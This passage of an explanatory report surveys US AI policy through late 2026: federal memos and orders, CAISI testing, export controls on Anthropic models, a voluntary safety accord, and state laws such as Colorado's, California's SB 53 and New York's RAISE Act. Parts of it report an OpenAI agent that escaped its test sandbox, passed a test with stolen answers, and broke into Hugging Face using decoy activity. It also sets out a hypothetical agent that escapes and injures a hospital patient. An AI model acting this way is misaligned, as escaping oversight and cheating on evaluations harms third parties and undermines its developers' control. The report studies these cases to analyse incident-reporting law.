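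Suppose a federal agency used the hiring tool from the example before the vendor fixed it, when it shortlisted 30% of men and 18% of women. The 2024 memorandum required the agency to address harmful bias even if it was legal. Under the 2025 version, the agency could argue that the gap needs no remedy because unintended gaps are legal. Friedler and Selbst say the administration misstates the law, but the agency's staff would be working under that administration.

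Even so, a surprising amount of the old guidance survived the change of president. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, described the new rules as a refinement of the old ones. The Blueprint only partly explains this continuity. Two Acts of Congress already required OMB to issue such guidance, and an order from President Trump's first term had set out principles for federal AI that neither he nor President Biden rescinded.

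### Colorado's AI law

Colorado tried to apply similar ideas to private companies. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, including impact assessments. Both ideas are prominent in the Blueprint, but researchers and civil rights groups had promoted them for years, so the resemblance does not prove that Colorado's legislators took them from the White House.

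The law never took effect. Colorado first postponed it from February to June 2026. After a legal challenge, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the retreat to concerns about overregulation, which also motivated the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

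Colorado's new AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a pending challenge by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services.

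If the retail chain's warehouse were in Colorado, the chain would have to tell applicants about the tool before using it. It would have to explain any rejection, and the tool's role in it, within 30 days. The applicant could correct false data and ask for a human review, which the chain would have to offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer would need the authority to overturn the decision and could not simply default to the tool's answer. The vendor would have to tell the chain about the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data it was trained on.

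Colorado's new law keeps the Blueprint's ideas about notice, explanation and human review but drops the impact assessments, so it does not require anyone to test whether a hiring tool disadvantages women. The 2025 federal memorandum does nearly the opposite, keeping the tests but removing the individual's right to notice. A rejected applicant who receives an explanation cannot tell from her own case that the tool shortlists fewer women. An agency's tests can reveal that pattern, but they don't inform her that software helped to reject her.

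Laws against discrimination still apply in Colorado, and a court would divide the fault between the vendor and the chain. Neither could use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other. There is an exception for vendors whose customers misuse a properly documented tool.

Developers of general-purpose models can mostly stay outside the new law. A chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or intends it for these decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using it for them. A company that supplies a component, such as a language model, does not count as a developer if it has no actual knowledge that a customer has built it into a covered tool. This spares suppliers from documenting uses they cannot foresee, but it also gives them a reason not to ask customers what they are building.

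Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation first, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

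## US federal policy since the Blueprint

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general law on what developers of general-purpose models must test or disclose. Presidents have relied on executive orders and voluntary agreements instead. For 18 days in June 2026, the government also used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models.

### The 2023 commitments and the Biden order

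In July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models for security risks before release, with help from outsiders, and to protect unreleased models from theft. They also promised to publish their models' capabilities and limitations and to develop watermarks or other ways to show that content came from an AI system. The promises about specific models applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined in a second round (The Verge, *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*).

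President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, made some of this reporting compulsory. It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, public health or safety. Until the Commerce Department chose another definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

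Companies had to tell the government about:

- their training plans, and how they protected training from attack
- who held the model's parameters, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team (adversarial) tests, and the safeguards the company had added

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on the tests. Until NIST issued that guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they ran on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself. The order did not require companies to run these tests, and they could still release a model after reporting alarming results.

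Owners of large computing clusters had to report where they were and how powerful. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its peak would take about a month to train a model that reached the reporting threshold:

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It also lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial capacity. Critics objected that Congress wrote the law to address shortages of military supplies, not to supervise software. That is true of its origins, but the order only required companies to provide information, which the statute allows. Using the same power to make companies fix their models would have been much harder to justify.

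President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about a year after the reporting began. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalised it.

### CAISI's agreements

The federal government continued to test AI models under agreements with developers after the change of president. The Biden administration had created an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for informing the public about the tests.

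In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models too, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). CAISI would look for cybersecurity, misuse and national security risks. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that the agreements cover joint research and tests after release.

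CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

CAISI has also become somewhat less independent of the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISI is formally part of the Commerce Department. This might help agencies coordinate. But staff who answer to the president's advisers could come under pressure to clear a favoured company's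 model or delay a rival's, and outsiders will find that hard to detect if CAISI publishes nothing.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic's April preview of Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws, led the administration to do more. PBS News reported that President Trump cancelled the signing of a first version of an executive order on 21 May, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

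The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a category called the "covered frontier model", defined by a model's cyber capabilities rather than its compute, size or number of users. Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring these "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to qualify, after consulting other officials.

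Only hacking ability puts a model in this category, so a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen would fall outside it if it were bad at hacking. The Biden order asked for test results on both capabilities. The Congressional Research Service sees this narrower focus as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

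The order tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can fix their software before attackers get the model.

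For example, suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 March and release it to the public on 1 April. The government could get access on 30 January, two months before the public release, because the 30-day limit applies only to its head start over partners such as the banks. The order does not limit how long partners can have the model before the public does.

Officials must protect the developer's trade secrets. They don't have to publish the test results, and they share them with developers only "as appropriate". The order doesn't specify what should happen if the tests go badly. It states that its provisions on frontier models don't authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that developers who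 take part still control when they release a model.

The rest of the order is mostly about defending computers. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. Other agencies must help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for this work. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

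### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic models without using the order. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which imposes export controls on a particular company without a public rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown calls the step unprecedented.

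Anthropic responded by disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published its directive. Outsiders therefore could not examine the reasoning behind it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

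Meanwhile, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, as DW also reported. OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these events left the scheme voluntary "in name only", because a developer that has seen a rival lose access to its customers will take the next request seriously. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It worries most that a president could use secret, unreviewed powers to punish opponents or help allies, and notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over defence contracts.

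The administration can reply that it used an existing export-control power, and that the no-licensing clause concerns only the order's own section on frontier models. This is probably the right reading, since the order expressly preserves agencies' other legal powers. But it means the clause does little to protect developers from needing official permission, which is the main practical effect of a licence. Anthropic could not restore full access to its models until officials lifted the controls, and OpenAI held back its broad launch until they approved it.

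### The testing framework that nobody has published

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was complete, but would not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day the White House hosted a meeting about it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

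Smaller developers complained about the secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours large companies, because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. A start-up cannot plan for a review if it does not know what would trigger one or what evidence to prepare.

In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for publication of the White House framework for testing AI models (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). CBS News confirmed that month that the document was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*,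 describes the framework as "very partly" revealed.

The framework was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked what influence the industry had had on it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). In the latest news, from around the beginning of November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration had declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy.

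The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on them and attackers could learn what officials consider dangerous. But it could publish the review procedure, including who conducts a review, how long it takes and how a company can challenge the result, without revealing the questions.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

By September, several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. President Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which consists of one page of commitments and one of signatures. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*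 (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the four layers of control that the accord calls for at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Published accounts of the accord do not answer the questions in the right-hand column.

| Layer | What the company should do | What remains undefined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking systems | Which tests to run and how much risk is too much |
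| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | How independent the team must be of those building the model |
| External audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who chooses the auditor, what access it gets and who sees its findings |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and ensure that staff fix problems | Whether the committee can stop a release |

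Unlike the June order, the accord covers biological and chemical risks and explicitly applies during training. Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act applies at that stage. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The accord, however, creates no legal duties. It allows for the possibility that its measures will eventually become law. President Trump called it "morally binding" and, Mascellino reports, told journalists that AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, did not sign the accord.

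The separate executive order that President Trump signed the same day replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). It does not impose any of these controls. A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

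### Can developers police themselves?

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, presented the accord as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A practical argument for self-policing is that it is faster than legislation. Developers know their models better than any regulator does and can change how they test them within a week, while Congress may take years to agree on a rule that is out of date when it passes.

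Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned", and Zuckerberg also stressed the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A bank will not buy an agent it expects to leak its customers' data. This incentive is much weaker when an agent harms someone who isn't a customer. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face could have done so whether or not Hugging Face was an OpenAI customer.

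Voluntary promises can gain some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that deceives customers about its safety practices. WilmerHale expects parts of the June order to be included in government purchasing standards and private contracts, and the same could happen to the accord. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to have "controls" if nobody has defined them.

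Recent evidence weighs against self-policing. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, an independent board committee might have acted on the warnings, and the fourth layer of the accord is a sensible response to this kind of failure. It will help only if the directors are willing to fall behind competitors.

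Competition puts the same pressure on careful companies here as under the EU code. A shared commitment reduces this pressure, but companies need a way to check that others are keeping it. The accord has no regulator to do this and does not require auditors to publish their findings, as far as is known. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

The four layers would be a reasonable outline for a law. Used in place of a law, they depend on each company to report its own failures. They also have the gap that the Congressional Research Service warned of in the June order, because they are voluntary and a major developer can decline to take part.

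### Political bias in models the government buys

The federal government has no general power to tell private companies what opinions their models may express, because the First Amendment protects speech, but it has more freedom to set conditions on the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Taft lists among Trump's main AI orders. It allows agencies to buy large language models only if the models follow two principles.

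Under the first principle, "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favour. It also criticises an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders.

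A vendor can show compliance by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. It does not have to reveal the model's parameters. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing a model if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem in time.

The order's supporters can fairly argue that a government should not pay for software that distorts history, but it is hard to decide what counts as neutral. If an official asks a model whether a minimum wage increase would cost jobs, the model can satisfy both principles by describing the disagreement among economists. Whether a past hiring policy was unfair, however, depends on values, and an agency may see bias in any answer that differs from the administration's.

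The rule could also affect people who have no dealings with the government. Developers usually sell versions of the same model to everyone, and retraining that model may be cheaper than keeping a separate federal version. The Center for American Progress also warns that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's content in return for permission to release it, though it does not claim this has happened.

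### Attempts to override state AI laws

State legislatures have been more active than Congress, and the administration regards their laws as an obstacle. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans in Congress tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December.

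The order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and to withhold some broadband funding from the states concerned, as far as the law allows. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules. It told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal law against deception overrides state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs".

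This last instruction uses the same idea as the order on ideological bias. In the administration's view, a law against algorithmic discrimination may force a model to give false answers to equalize results across groups. Some rules could do that, but this poorly describes a duty to find out why a hiring tool rejects more women. In the earlier example, the vendor made its tool fairer by removing an irrelevant proxy, without making it give false answers about anyone.

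Colorado's original AI law was an early federal target. The Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against it, Pillsbury reports, and the state later replaced the law with a narrower one.

The order cannot cancel a state law. Federal law prevails over state law under the US Constitution, but a president's policy preferences are not federal law. To set aside a state law, a court would need to find that it conflicts with an Act of Congress, a regulation that Congress authorised or the Constitution. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) makes this case in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), and has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. Its argument is convincing, but a state facing a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money might still weaken a law that would have survived in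 court.

The administration therefore still needs Congress. In March 2026 it sent legislators a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. Its recommendations include overriding state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The case for a single national standard is that a small company can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. That case is weaker if the standard imposes few duties on companies, because people in states with stronger laws would lose protection.

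### Congress after the November 2026 elections

A draft bill from June came closest to a compromise. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a federal framework that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The time limit would give Congress a reason to revisit the subject. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

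By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

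The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose its reasons, the developer could challenge the restriction in court, and Congress could overrule it. This would let the government act quickly in an emergency, as it did in June, while making the power harder to abuse.

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new members to favour heavy regulation but notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Londono hopes this will produce light rules aimed at the main risks.

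President Trump and the many Democrats who want binding federal duties have reason to bargain. Trump needs Congress to override state laws reliably, and the Democrats cannot easily pass those duties without him. They would have to agree on how much of the states' existing rules for frontier developers to keep.

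## California and New York: binding rules for frontier developers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of SB 53's text. Illinois has enacted a third law of this kind, according to the think tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026).

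SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it and convened the experts who wrote the California report on frontier AI policy. SB 53 puts that report's recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the bill's approach "very light-touch" in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

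SB 53 requires disclosure but does not set a safety standard. A company can release a dangerous model without violating the law, as long as it has published the required documents, made no misleading statements and followed its own rules.

### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, initial training of a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. If reinforcement learning then adds 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds the threshold.

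Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

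- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information already publicly available in a similar form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Every item on the list concerns what a model does or helps someone do, so SB 53 is almost entirely about capability risk and does not cover deepfakes, hate speech or biased hiring.

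### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. The company chooses the content. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

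The duty to comply makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding. It also gives the company a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. Smaller developers have to report only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The system cards that many developers already publish with their models can serve as the report.

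Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential. They matter because a company's staff often use its most capable model well before the public does.

Both large and small developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

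- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

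A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a frontier model's parameters until someone was hurt as a result.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this provision.

SB 53 also protects employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who has used it.

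However, this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. A sales engineer who discovers that the company has falsified a risk report can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, because the falsification is illegal. A sales engineer who sees a serious danger that breaks no law is less protected.

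### How New York's RAISE Act differs

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that replaced much of the text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the original had a threshold covering models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. The final version dropped this threshold and a requirement for outside audits.

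The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. It differs mainly in how the state administers the law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
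| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" each matter | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" each matter |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or as the company specifies | Quarterly, or as the office agrees |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, naming major owners |
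| Who pays for supervision | The state | Large developers, in shares |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

New York's most important addition may be its office's power to write new rules. The office can consider further reporting requirements, such as what a company must disclose after an incident. California's legislature would have to pass another law to make most such changes, although a state department must recommend updates to the existing law's definitions each year from 2027.

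### A worked example: an agent in a hospital network

Suppose a large developer sells a model in California and New York and also uses it for internal research. At 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff discover that a research agent running on the model has escaped its test environment and entered a hospital's network. The agent has disrupted equipment and injured a patient, and it is still active.

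The company has lost control of a frontier model and someone is injured, so this is a critical safety incident under both laws.

| Deadline | Who must be told | Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 am, Tuesday 2 March | Police or another appropriate authority, because patients are still in danger | Both |
| 9 am, Thursday 4 March | New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |

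The gap between the two states' deadlines could be even wider. If the company spends a week establishing that its agent caused the injury, it could argue that it "discovered" the incident only at the end of that week, and that California's 15 days start then. New York's period would have started on 1 March if the facts that day supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

The report can be very short. Both laws require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use. Neither law requires the company to tell the hospital or the public, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. Both states will publish anonymised annual summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

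New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If the agent ran on an unreleased model that had never been developed or used there, the company would have to report only to California.

### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

If nobody had been injured in the hospital, the company might not have had to report anything. Something similar happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

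Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm of a sort that the breach did not cause, which leaves the one about deception. It has three conditions:

- **The model deceived its developer.** The agent tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which arguably counts. It could also be seen as using every available means to finish the task.
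- **This happened outside a test designed to elicit it.** The test was about hacking skill in a closed environment, not about attacking a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
- **It showed materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to meet, because the financial damage was limited and the breach was a long way from 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, agrees that none of the three state laws would have required a report. Bailey adds that the attack included decoy activity. The law counts only deception of the developer, however, and the decoys seem to have been aimed at Hugging Face's defenders.

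Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive or the risk has grown without an investigation, which the report is supposed to start. They suggest that loss of control and model theft should be reportable even if nobody is harmed. This seems right, particularly when a report takes only a few sentences. A broader duty would produce more false alarms, but it is better for the office to receive a few unnecessary reports than to learn from a company blog that a model has escaped.

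Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. According to Moses, the recommendations were due on 16 November. California has also passed two laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require people who audit AI to register from 2029.

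### Training data: AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

Since 1 January 2026, a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers to disclose information about their training data. It has no compute or revenue threshold and covers generative AI systems and services publicly available to Californians that were released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the data's sources, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and any use of synthetic data.

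Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, found the summaries from OpenAI and Google vague. They argue that the law requires the wrong kind of information for some of its purposes. A photographer cannot find out from the required summaries, or from ones that follow the EU's template, whether a developer used her pictures. She would need a way to look up a particular picture and get a yes or no. Outsiders also cannot easily check a summary by prompting the model, because a model can learn from a document without reproducing it.

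xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, as well as the Fifth and Fourteenth, which protect property and due process.

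On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He ruled on the evidence so far, and xAI could still win at trial. The company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In mid-2026 the non-profit CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later that year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

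### What outside reviewers found in the frameworks

Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, most had voluntarily committed to publishing a framework. Some may be too small to fall under California's requirement to do so.

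The frameworks were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%, so companies could do much better using measures their peers had already adopted.

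By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions of their frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged the frameworks to have "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

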